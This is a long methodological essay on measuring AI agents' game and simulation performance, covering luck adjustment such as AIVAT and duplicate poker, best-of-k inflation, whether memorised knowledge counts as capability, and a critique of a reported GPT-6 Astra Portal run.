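| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, best setting | −16.0 |
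| Always folds (gives up the hand) | −64.6 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.1 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 |

GPT-4 lost about twice as much at poker as a player that folded every hand, although it lost less than half as much as the random player, which might suggest some skill. GPT-4o did no better than the player that folded every hand. Provost and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes mistook its own cards.

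The equivalent in a simulated shop is an agent that does nothing. In Backlund and Petersson's vending machine task, such an agent would lose only the $2 daily fee. Judging by Claude 3.5 Haiku's figures, its runs lasted about 62 days, over which an idle agent's balance would fall from $500 to about $376. Haiku finished with $373 on average, roughly what it would have had by doing nothing.

Luck also affects baseline scores. The evaluator should run baselines on the same seeds as the agent. If the published score is the agent's best of five runs, the evaluator should compare it with the baseline's best of five.

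### Duplicate deals

A weak poker player can win for a long time with good cards. In duplicate poker, two players play a set of deals and then play the same deals again with their seats and cards exchanged, so both benefit from the same good cards. If player A wins 12 big blinds with a pair of aces, and player B later wins 9 with the same aces, A comes out 3 ahead.

In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played poker, with each pair playing the same 10,000 deals twice. The betting could differ between the two plays of a deal, so some luck remained. Even after 180,000 hands per model, the likely ranges for the win rates of Claude Opus 4.5 (17.6 big blinds per 100 hands) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (12.8) overlapped.

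Exchanging positions helps most when the starting deal largely decides the outcome. Goodman and colleagues estimated that the exchange lowers the variance of a single poker result from 0.249 to 0.113. In the ten other tabletop games they compared, the variance fell by no more than 18%, and in the card game Dominion it hardly changed.

### Subtracting the value of chance events

A more powerful method adjusts each result for the luck in it. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard version for poker. It needs a value function, which estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position.

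Suppose one card is still to come, and one card in four would help the player. The value function estimates that the player will win 60 chips after a helpful card and lose 20 after any other. Before the card comes, the player's expected winnings are 0.25 × 60 − 0.75 × 20 = 0. A helpful card therefore counts as 60 chips of good luck, and any other card as 20 chips of bad luck.

Now suppose the player actually wins 70 chips after a helpful card and loses 25 otherwise. Subtracting the luck gives 70 − 60 = 10 in the first case and −25 + 20 = −5 in the second. The average result is the same either way:

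- Raw: 0.25 × 70 − 0.75 × 25 = −1.25
- Adjusted: 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5 = −1.25

But the standard deviation falls from about 41 chips to 6.5, so the evaluator needs far fewer hands to measure the average.

In general, the adjusted result is

*v* + Σ (E[*u*(*a*)] − *u*(*o*)),

where *v* is the amount actually won, *u* the value function, *a* ranges over the possible outcomes of a chance event, *o* is the outcome that occurred, and the sum covers all the chance events in the hand. Each correction averages zero as long as the odds are right, so the method doesn't favour any player even if the value function is poor. A poor value function just removes less of the luck.

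AIVAT removes more of the luck when the evaluator knows one player's strategy exactly, as with a poker program. Good players choose partly at random, and AIVAT corrects for the known player's random choices as it does for the cards. It also averages over all the cards that the known player could have held, because the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same.

In no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT cut the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 chips to 8.10. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten. MIVAT, an older method that corrects only for chance events, cut the standard deviation to 21.29, which reduces the number of hands by only about a third. Most of AIVAT's advantage therefore came from knowing a player's strategy.

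Provost and colleagues used AIVAT, and their 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 at its highest setting cost $1,915. Ten times as many hands would have cost about $19,000. *PokerSkill* (2026) estimates an even larger saving on the same platform, a factor of about 30.

#### Fixing the value function first

The adjustment can reverse a result, so readers need to be able to trust the value function. The poker program Pluribus, for example, lost chips overall in its best-known match against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it had outplayed them.

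In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed that this method can be abused by choosing the value function after seeing the results. Using the hands from the Pluribus match, they found one value function that made every player appear to have won more than two big blinds per hand, when poker players consider a tenth of one immense. Other choices made it appear, with overwhelming statistical significance, that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. The corrections average zero only if the value function doesn't depend on the results it corrects, so the evaluator must choose it before the first hand.

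### Using these methods in NetHack and a simulated shop

| Method | What it needs | NetHack | Simulated shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared seeds | Random events that don't depend on the agent's actions | Partly | Yes, with separate random numbers for each kind of event |
| Simple baselines | A short script | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate deals | Two sides that can swap places | No | Only if shops compete |
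| Luck adjustment | Known odds and a value function | Difficult | Yes, for weather and demand |

Shared seeds work less well in NetHack than in a shop simulation, because the way an agent fights can change the levels it finds later. In a shop simulation, the simulator can draw the weather for day 90 from its own random number stream, so every agent gets the same weather however many orders it has placed. If several shops compete on one street, the evaluator can also rerun the simulation with the agents' locations swapped.

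A simple luck adjustment for a simulated shop uses the weather. Let *w* be the number of hot days in a run and *ω* the number expected from the simulator's weather formula. The evaluator replaces the profit *v* with *v* − *c*(*w* − *ω*), where *c* is the profit that an extra hot day usually brings. The adjustment works because the agent can't change the weather. The number of sales would be a bad choice for *w*, since it depends on how well the agent runs the shop. If hot days and profit have a correlation of 0.5, the best choice of *c* removes 0.5², or 25%, of the variance in profit. The evaluator should estimate *c* from earlier runs, for the reason Kim and Sandholm give.

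NetHack's code contains the odds of every roll, but nobody has a good estimate of how losing three health points on dungeon level 4 affects the final score. The progression curves could serve as a rough value function, but they leave out health and equipment. There is also no opponent with a known strategy, so the evaluator would get only the smaller saving from correcting for chance events. For most evaluators, it is simpler to run the agent more times on new seeds.

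### The best of several runs

As with the NetHack lifetimes, reporting the best of *k* runs raises a score by chance alone. If the scores are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected best depends only on the average, the standard deviation and *k*.

| Runs (*k*) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Agent that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10 |
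|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 38.7 |

Comparing agents by their best run also favours erratic ones. Suppose one agent averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 18 with a standard deviation of 12. The first is better on a typical run, but its expected best of ten runs is about 28, compared with 36 for the second. Most NetHack runs score little and a few score a lot, so the scores aren't normally distributed, and the table is only a rough guide to figures such as the best-of-five scores that Fox and colleagues report.

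"Best of six" can mean the score of the best single run or the share of problems solved in at least one of the six runs, which is called pass@*k* (here, pass@6). *SWE-agent* (2024) ran a coding agent six times on the same set of software problems. The agent solved 17.94% on average and 18.67% in its best run, so choosing the best run hardly mattered. But it solved different problems each time, and it solved 32.67% of them in at least one run, nearly twice the average.

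An evaluator with several recorded runs can calculate the expected result for any smaller *k* without running the agent again. If an agent solved a task in *c* of five runs, the probability that *k* of those runs, chosen at random, include a success is

1 − C(5 − *c*, *k*) / C(5, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An agent that succeeded twice in five runs has a 40% chance with one attempt and a 90% chance with three. For graded scores, the evaluator averages the best score over every possible group of *k* runs. If five runs scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the average is 6, the expected best of two is 10 and the best of five is 20.

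The average score shows what to expect from one attempt, which is what matters to someone who will let an agent run a shop for a year. The best of *k* shows what to expect if you can afford *k* attempts, can tell which was best, and aren't harmed by the failures. A programmer can run the software's tests on several proposed fixes and keep the one that passes, but a shop owner can't go back and choose the year in which the agent didn't collapse. A third measure, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, suits tasks where any failure does serious harm. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in four attempts, but only a 6% chance of four successes.

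Changing how a score is calculated breaks comparisons over time. In July 2026, Epoch AI switched its board game score from the average of the last fifth of the playthroughs to the better of the last two, to match its study of human players. It warns that the old and new scores aren't directly comparable. If scores had a standard deviation of two objectives between playthroughs, the new rule alone would raise the average score by about 1.1 objectives.

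Choosing tasks by their results in a single run causes a related error. Zhang and colleagues picked one group of tasks that their agent had failed at least some of the time and another that it had always solved. When they reran both groups without changing the agent, success on the first rose from 46.4% to 50.8%, and success on the second fell from 100% to 92.9%. An evaluator who had changed the agent's prompt between the two runs would have wrongly concluded that the new prompt helped with the hard tasks and hurt performance on the easy ones.

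## Whether prior knowledge should count as capability

An evaluator who tests an agent on many new seeds, allows for luck and runs every model in the same harness must still decide how to treat what the model already knew. Suppose an agent gets deep into NetHack because it remembers the wiki. Some researchers would accept its score as a measure of capability, while others would object that the score mostly reflects what the developers trained it on. One could also argue that nobody can separate remembering from reasoning well enough to settle the question.

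### Skill that a developer can buy

The best-known argument against counting prior knowledge is the one that Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made before he co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer can raise a program's skill at any known task by writing knowledge into it or by giving it more training data.
2. Neither has to make the program any better at tasks that are new to it.
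3. A machine's high skill at a known task is therefore not evidence that it could handle a new one.
4. A measure of intelligence should allow for the knowledge and data a system has had, and ask how efficiently it turned them into new skills.

For the second step, he imagines a table that stores an action for each of a huge number of situations in a video game. In an unfamiliar situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited recordings, the table could play the game very well, but it would be useless at any other game.

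The third step sounds odd because it doesn't hold for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program may have become strong in a way that doesn't help it do anything else.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skill across a range of tasks. The measure allows for what the system knew before it started (its priors), the practice it has had (its experience), and how far the tasks go beyond that practice (their generalisation difficulty). For a single task, his formula comes to

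value × skill × *G* / (*P* + *E*),

which he averages over all the tasks and over the different courses of practice the system might get. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. The other terms use *H*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, here a program that plays well enough:

- *P*, for priors, is the share of that program's length that the system's starting state already supplies.
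- *E*, for experience, adds up how much each new piece of data shortens what is still missing, again as a share of *H*.
- *G*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing for someone who has both the starting system and the simplest program that did best in practice.

Suppose the shortest program that plays some game to a given standard is 1,000 bits long. Agent A starts with a few general ideas that supply 100 bits (*P* = 0.1) and learns 300 more as it plays (*E* = 0.3), and its *G* is 0.5. Agent B has read a guide that supplies 800 bits (*P* = 0.8) and learns 100 more as it plays (*E* = 0.1), and its *G* is 0.1. If both reach the standard, A gets 0.5/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25 and B gets 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.11. The guide lowers B's result by raising *P* and reducing *G*.

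Only relevant knowledge has this effect. A language model that has read a million novels loses almost nothing by it when it plays NetHack.

Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. He accepts that skill is the right measure when the task is the goal, as it is for someone who only wants a chess program. His definition fits the claim that a model learns new things well, and evaluators test that claim with newly written games.

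### Can anyone calculate it?

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. He also objects that *G* is a ratio of program lengths, and the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Chollet treats this dependence as harmless because any language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, but the translator can be long enough to change the ratio greatly. If the lengths are 1 and 100, *G* is 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both, *G* is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

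An evaluator could avoid this by settling on one simple language, as Gurevich acknowledges. But no program can compute these lengths, even approximately, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a real agent's result, and the numbers for agents A and B had to be invented.

This matters less because Chollet doesn't rely on the formula in practice. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge and measuring how much experience each needs to reach the same standard.

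The choice of standard can change which agent counts as the more efficient learner. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that measuring intelligence by learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. Suppose agent A reaches 50% on a new game in 5 episodes and 70% in 60, while agent B reaches 50% in 10 and 70% in 20. A learns faster if the standard is 50%, and B if it is 70%. Fixing the standard in advance, as Chollet requires, gives the comparison a definite answer, but another evaluator could reasonably choose a different standard and get the opposite answer.

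### Every test assumes some knowledge

Comparing systems with similar knowledge also faces the objection that no test is free of priors. In 1949, the psychologist Raymond Cattell designed an intelligence test meant to be free of cultural influence, but later scholars concluded that this is hard to achieve.

Chollet agrees that any test involves prior knowledge. He argues that a test should list the knowledge it assumes and keep that list close to what humans are born with. His original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, assume much the same core knowledge as the newer ARC games, plus the ability to count and compare small numbers.

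This is a good answer for the puzzles themselves, because anyone can read the list and dispute it, and there are grounds to do so. He admitted that psychologists had not settled what humans are born with, and that his puzzles might not capture it. The list has also changed, since *ARC-AGI-3* adds gravity and momentum and drops counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this knowledge as something children typically acquire before the age of four, which is a looser standard than being born with it.

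The list also doesn't limit the prior knowledge a test-taker brings. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Today's models may have practised on many similar puzzles, and the newer games don't correct for this because they score an agent by its number of moves, which measures experience during the test and leaves out *P*.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in the harness that preserves its reasoning, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Like its score, this result is much less impressive if the model had trained on similar games.

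### Counting whatever the system can do

The argument for counting prior knowledge is that companies use capability scores to decide whether to use a system, and safety teams use them to decide whether to release it. The results of either decision depend on what the system does, regardless of how it gained the ability.

The argument for counting prior knowledge is especially strong when the score is meant to measure danger. If an agent breaks into a bank's computers, the bank loses as much money whether the agent worked out the method itself or had read about it on a forum. A safety team that excluded prior knowledge would give a low score to a model that learned new games slowly but could recite a dangerous procedure from memory.

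Several proposed yardsticks for artificial general intelligence (AGI) favor counting prior knowledge as capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the Levels of AGI framework rates systems by their capabilities, not the processes behind them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which depend in good part on knowledge. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties, including memory, learning and reasoning, and focuses on what a system can accomplish with each, whatever the mechanism.

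All this supports claims about what a particular system delivers. The objection is that the job may change after the test. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably. Anyone who had judged it by its matches against the top players would have overrated it.

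A defender can reply that those matches were too narrow a test of what the program could do. A better test would have included unusual opponents and still measured performance. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues want private test tasks because the score of a system that has seen the solutions gives little indication of how it will do elsewhere. They also want separate trials of any system in the job it will do. On this view, prior knowledge counts as capability unless it is knowledge of the test itself.

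The reply works if the evaluator can list how the job might change. This is feasible for a vending machine, where suppliers fail, prices move and the weather changes, but nobody could write such a list for a general assistant. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which scores a system on the tasks it is meant to do, from ability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure the abilities it could bring to any task. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports his view that the former suits specialised systems and the latter more general ones. This seems to me a good rule for buyers too, since a score on known tasks is less useful when the job is harder to predict.

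### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists have argued about knowledge and reasoning in people for much longer. In 1943 Cattell proposed splitting general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little help from earlier learning, and crystallised intelligence, the use of what a person has learned, such as vocabulary or school algebra.

His student John Horn illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe each, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can call the number of one-legged patients *x* and work out *x* + 2 × (100 − *x*)/2 = 100. A child who has never studied algebra might notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, so there must be 100 shoes. A test that marks only the answer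 can't show which method someone used.

Chollet wants tests of flexibility to leave out crystallised abilities, because a system that learns efficiently will soon develop them anyway. The third position is that tests can't cleanly exclude these abilities, because reasoning always depends on some knowledge. Learning from data always requires assumptions about the data, and knowing more makes further learning easier.

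He concedes much of this. He treats strategies for learning as part of intelligence, and knowledge about the world as something to control for. But in a footnote he calls the boundary between them subjective, because knowledge helps people acquire skills. The human ability to navigate a flat space, for example, could count as either.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that a model reasons well only in domains it knows enough about. It goes too far in claiming that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by domain knowledge. In tests by Dubey and colleagues, players took about 20 minutes to finish a two-minute game once its familiar cues were removed. Chollet's 2019 paper notes that people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

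One objection to the third position is that the two kinds of intelligence change differently as people age. By common estimates, fluid intelligence peaks at around 27 and then declines, while crystallised intelligence holds steady or grows until about 65. Another is that evaluators can change what a model knows, for instance by adding a manual, without changing the model. Defenders of the position can accept both facts, because abilities that grow at different rates can still depend on each other, and adding a manual doesn't show how a model would plan with no knowledge at all.

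This matters most for the claim that one model plans better than another when both have the same knowledge. The claim still makes sense, but it holds only for the knowledge the evaluator supplied, and a longer manual might change the ranking.

### Four hard cases

Few people would say that someone who read the NetHack wiki and then played well had cheated, and an employer hiring NetHack players would be glad to have them. On Chollet's measure, a second player who reached the same level without the wiki might rank higher, because the wiki gave the first player a great deal of relevant information. But the second player may have needed hundreds of games, which also carry information. The first player took less time but perhaps didn't use less information, and Chollet allows that time is another kind of efficiency worth measuring.

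A model that gets the wiki at run time is in much the same position as the reader. His formula adds priors and experience, so moving the wiki from the training data to the prompt leaves *P* + *E* about the same but raises *G*, because the model no longer starts with the answers. This fits the common intuition that applying an unfamiliar manual on the spot takes more ability than remembering it. For a fair comparison with people, Burnell and colleagues would give the human players the same instructions and tools, which here means the wiki.

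The three positions differ most over a model trained on millions of NetHack games. Chollet would call the trained model a product of intelligence and look for the intelligence itself in the training method. Strong play on new dungeons wouldn't change his mind, because they are only new levels of a game the developers knew about. By contrast, *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as intelligent in a subject if it reliably gets the answers right, even if its developers have frozen it so that it can't learn, and treats learning speed as a separate dimension.

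*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines a system as memorising if its description has to grow with the number of its outputs, and as knowing if its description stays the same size while the number of outputs grows without limit. A table of NetHack moves would need new entries for every new dungeon, so it would be memorising. A network of fixed size that played well in every dungeon would know NetHack in this sense, however many games it took to learn.

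An experiment proposed by Chollet could show how far the player's skill extends. An independent arbiter would write several variants of a game, hide them from the developers, and measure how much practice the trained system needs to reach a set standard on each. A player that had learned to manage danger and supplies in general should need much less practice than one that had learned only NetHack.

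When agents use a hand-written skill library, such as the one Cupiał and colleagues gave their NetHack agents, it is unclear whether the score measures the agents' ability or their developers'. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is handling situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is handling situations new to both the system and its developers. If a program escapes from a monster its developers had planned for, the escape shows only the developers' foresight.

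Burnell and colleagues would still score the whole system, including built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and outsiders may be unable to separate them. They acknowledge that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The simplest remedy is to state whether a score belongs to the model alone or to the model with its tools. For the runs in which Astra could write and execute code, ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human players had no such tools.

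### Words and facts

This dispute is partly about words. People who disagree about whether to call the frozen NetHack player intelligent could still agree on every score it would get. Epoch AI handled a similar case sensibly. When it banned the overpowered card from its board game, it called the trick legitimate and explained that it wanted to measure something else.

Other parts are factual, and evidence could settle them. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. One way to answer is to test whether systems that learn new puzzles efficiently also do well at useful work they haven't met before. Chollet expected that they would, but called the idea highly speculative and compared it with earlier researchers' hopes for chess. When he wrote, no machine could do his puzzles well enough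 for anyone to check. Several models now can, so researchers could compare their puzzle scores with how quickly they learn unfamiliar jobs.

Whether models depend on domain knowledge more than people do is also a factual question, which an evaluator could test by giving both the same altered games and comparing how much their performance drops. The disguised tic-tac-toe games suggest that the drop is small for strong models when the rules are simple, but nobody has a comparable result for a game as large as NetHack.

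## Designing one study, and judging a published claim

The controls from the earlier sections fit into a single experiment. This takes fewer runs than testing each control separately, because every run serves several comparisons. Evaluators who disagree about whether prior knowledge counts as capability can still use the same study, provided it reports the effect of that knowledge separately.

### Eight versions of one test

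Suppose a game has ten stages that the player must complete in order, on maps that the software generates from a seed. The score is the percentage of stages completed. The evaluator varies three things:

- The rules are either the original ones or an altered set that differs early in the game.
- The prompt contains either a complete manual for the rules in force or a manual of the same length for some other game.
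- The harness is either minimal, with recent observations and ordinary commands, or full, with a searchable record, room for notes and a program that describes the screen.

That makes eight versions. The agent plays each one on the same 20 seeds, which comes to 160 runs per model.

Before the first run, the evaluator should move every tip about the game from the harness to the manual. Otherwise, the comparison between harnesses will partly reflect differences in domain knowledge. The altered rules should not change the map generator, so that seed 7 produces the same map in all eight versions. The evaluator should randomize the order of the runs, because a provider may change the model during the weeks the study takes.

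Here are some invented average scores:

| | Original rules, no manual | Original rules, manual | Altered rules, no manual | Altered rules, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal harness | 20 | 26 | 9 | 20 |
| Full harness | 34 | 42 | 16 | 36 |

With the full harness and no manual, the agent scores 34 in the original game and 16 in the altered one, a drop of 18 points. With the right manual, the drop is only 6 points, from 42 to 36. An agent with the right manual doesn't need to remember the rules, so the 6 points mostly reflect how much harder the altered game is. The remaining 12 points estimate the effect of memorised knowledge. Comparing the manual's benefit in the two games gives the same 12 points, since the manual adds 20 points in the altered game and only 8 in the original, where the model has already memorised much of its content.

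The manual serves the same purpose here as the solver did for the altered games, and using it requires the same assumption about added difficulty. As before, the 12 points include harm from false beliefs. They exclude anything the agent remembers that is true in both versions, because it raises all eight scores equally.

The supplied manual adds 8 points in the original game and 20 in the altered one. An evaluator should publish both figures, because their average of 14 matches neither game. The full harness adds 14 points in the original game without the manual and 16 with it, but only 7 in the altered game without the manual.

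If scores on the same seed have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 12-point estimate combines four cells, so its standard error is about 4.5. The same estimate for the minimal harness is 5 points, and the 7-point gap between the two estimates has a standard error of about 6.3. So 160 runs are too few to show whether memorised knowledge matters more with a better harness.

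### Playing one stage at a time

The agent still scores 58 points below a perfect score with the original rules, the manual and the full harness, and poor coherence explains only part of this gap.

To test the remainder, the evaluator has a competent player complete the game on each seed and saves it at the start of every stage. The agent then plays each stage separately, with the same manual and harness and a correct summary of what has happened so far. Suppose it completes 90% of these single stages. If a failure at one stage had nothing to do with the stages before it, the agent would complete on average

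0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.9

stages of a full game, for a score of 59. So 41 of the missing 58 points come from failures that also happen in short play. The other 17 appear only when the agent has to play the whole game, and they are the best estimate of what poor coherence costs it.

This estimate may be too high, because the competent player reaches stage 5 with better equipment than the agent would. To check, the evaluator can save the agent's own games at the start of a stage, then clear the history, supply a correct summary and let the agent continue. If the agent does much better than in the original run, it had lost track of something. If it does no better, its position was probably already bad, although its own earlier mistakes may have caused that.

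### Costs, and a smaller design

The single stages add 200 short runs, about as much play as 20 full games. The whole study would cost about $800 per model at the $4.35 that Cupiał and colleagues paid for an average NetHack episode, and about $103,000 at the $571 per run of the Portal game described below.

When runs are that expensive, the evaluator can keep the four combinations of rules and manual in the full harness and add one version with the minimal harness, the original rules and no manual. With ten seeds each, these five versions take 50 runs and cost about $28,600. This design measures what the harness adds only under the original rules without the manual, so the evaluator would miss that it adds half as much in the altered game. The standard error of the 12-point estimate rises to 6.3, so the estimate could well be due to chance. There is also no money for the single stages, so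 the evaluator can't separate the effect of coherence from everything else that went wrong.

Running only four of the eight versions, chosen so that each setting appears twice, would be a bad choice here, though textbooks on experimental design offer it as a neater way to save runs. One such set has the scores 34, 26, 9 and 36. The joint effect of rules and manual, which is the estimate of memorised knowledge, comes from 34 + 36 − 26 − 9. The effect of the harness comes from the same sum, so the study couldn't tell the two apart.

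*GameReplica* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild web games from what they see on screen. It compares models in one fixed harness, then compares harnesses with one fixed model. This design ranks both with fewer runs than testing every pairing, but it can't show whether the harness that suits the chosen model would also suit the others.

### GPT-6 Astra finishes Portal

Published claims rarely come with this many controls. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that GPT-6 Astra had finished Portal, a puzzle video game that Valve released in 2007, without human help. The player fires two linked openings onto walls, floors or ceilings, and anything that enters one comes out of the other at the same speed.

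According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, a hobbyist known as CozyBlaze ran the experiment, connecting the model to Portal through a modified program. The program paused the game while the model thought, then ran it for as long as the model's next sequence of inputs took. Astra made 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's normal prices but were covered by CozyBlaze's $200 subscription. CozyBlaze said that people shouldn't treat the run as a benchmark.

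*Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026) gives more of the set-up from CozyBlaze's public notes. The run took 23 hours and 43 minutes. CozyBlaze told the model only to complete the game, gave it no hints, and switched off web search and general command-line and browser tools. Each turn, the model received a screenshot 360 pixels high, the character's exact coordinates and the camera angle. It could plan up to about 99 seconds of play at once. A shortage of computing capacity interrupted the session, and CozyBlaze switched the model to a faster mode after resuming it.

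Later coverage left out some of these details. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* says Astra beat Portal "in just a few hours", though only the edited video is about two hours long. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra finaliza el videojuego Portal de principio a fin* (2026) compares the character's precise movements to those of an aimbot, a program that aims for the player in shooting games. Much of that precision comes from the set-up, because the model works out its moves while the game is paused and software then carries them out exactly.

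### What the run shows about knowledge

With web search off, the model still had whatever it had learned about Portal in training. Portal has been documented in detail for years, as Hardwareluxx's *Nach über 23 Stunden durchgespielt* and Antipov's *Astra прошла Portal за сутки. ИИ больше не просит человека нажать кнопку* (2026) point out. Antipov concludes that the run isn't a clean test of learning an unknown game, but Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes the model as exploring "an unfamiliar 3D environment".

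Prior knowledge is a bigger concern here than in NetHack, because Portal's rooms never change and a walkthrough covers each of them. Still, a model that knows the player should fall into a portal on the floor to fly across a gap has to work out where to point the camera. Astra had to find the right surfaces in small screenshots and correct its aim after misses, and a written guide would have helped little with that.

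An evaluator could measure the effect of the walkthroughs by comparing the agent's results on Portal's original rooms with its results on new rooms built from the game's usual parts. Mirror images of the original rooms would be a useful second test, because they are just as hard but make directions like "the ledge on the left" wrong. Dividing the price of the whole run by Portal's 20 numbered test rooms gives roughly $30 per room. At that price, five attempts at each of ten original and ten new rooms would cost about $3,000.

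An agent can also play without human help and still have a great deal of information about the game. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* describes an October run in which Astra finished the orc starting zone in 40 minutes without dying. The agent took the locations of quests and monsters from the server's data files and wrote a route-finding program that used the server's navigation maps. These files are the data that the game itself runs on, though the developer compares using them to researching quests on a fan site. The result is good evidence that Astra can write software to play a game, but it doesn't give much indication of how Astra would play with only what a human player sees.

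### Coherence and the harness

The run is better evidence of coherence, because Astra kept working towards one goal for nearly a day and recovered from failed attempts. CozyBlaze gave it no guidance until the credits, when he asked it to leave them running.

Portal makes this easier than many long games do, though. Little from one room matters in the next, and when the character dies the game reloads a recent save, so an agent that makes a bad mistake loses only a few minutes. In NetHack the same agent would lose the game, and in a simulated shop it might run out of money 50 days later. Finishing Portal is therefore closer to solving a series of short puzzles than to carrying out one long plan.

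The harness also contributed to the result. PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra самостоятельно прошла Portal без помощи человека* reports that CozyBlaze updated the harness before the run to use Astra's new way of managing its context. Similar features greatly raised Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, so this update may have helped a lot. Judging by Hardwareluxx's token counts, the model received about 130,000 input tokens per tool call on average, nearly all of them text it had already processed.

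The coordinates, which PlayGround.ru describes as part of the system's latest version, meant the model didn't have to estimate its position from the picture. The pauses removed the need for quick reactions. Antipov notes that pausing doesn't solve the puzzles. But the 3,336 calls cover about two hours of play, so the model could check the screen about once every two seconds of game time and think without a time limit before moving again.

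A rerun without the coordinates would show how much they helped, and a second model in the same harness would show how much of the result is due to Astra. Infobae contrasts the run with the public struggles of Anthropic's Claude in a Pokémon game a year and a half earlier. The two runs differ in model, game and harness, so the contrast can't show which of them made the difference.

### One run

A player pressing random keys would never finish Portal, so luck can't explain how Astra was able to do it, but it could still explain why Astra finished on this occasion. A single success can't rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that its true chance of finishing is only 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out any chance below about 74%, and those attempts would cost about $5,700.

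The number of earlier attempts matters for the same reason. An agent with a 10% chance of finishing has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. CozyBlaze reported a lot of progress, and the system had earlier versions. If those versions also played Portal, CozyBlaze improved the harness on the same game later used as the test.

Antipov also describes Minecraft runs by two other developers, which give some idea of how much results vary. They asked Astra to get a diamond, which took about six hours in the first run, about four in another and 79 minutes in a third. The third run used a different seed and gave the character night vision, so the gap isn't all luck. In one run the character died in two falls before Astra used a boat to get safely to the bottom of a cave. That is good evidence of recovery from errors but weaker evidence of invention, because players have long used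 boats to survive falls and the model may have remembered the trick.

The Portal run therefore supports only the claim that Astra can finish a well-documented game at least once, for about $571 of tokens, when it has this controller, exact position data and unlimited time to think. Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games are much better evidence that it can learn a new game.

### What a report should state

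Some reports already come close to what a reader needs. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers another well-known puzzle game, and lists each model's success rate with one attempt and with three, along with its turns, output tokens and total cost. A report of an outcome score should state:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting and its training cutoff, with any change made during the run;
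- everything the harness supplied, including tips, coordinates, memory, code tools and pauses;
- whether the levels are fixed or generated, and how the evaluator chose the seeds;
- how much people have written about the environment, and what the model could already answer about it before playing;
- the number of runs, including failed and abandoned ones, and the rule for choosing which to report;
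- the average and the spread, next to the scores of a simple baseline and of people under the same conditions;
- the limits on steps, tokens, time and money, and what ended each run;
- any human intervention, and where to find the full transcripts.
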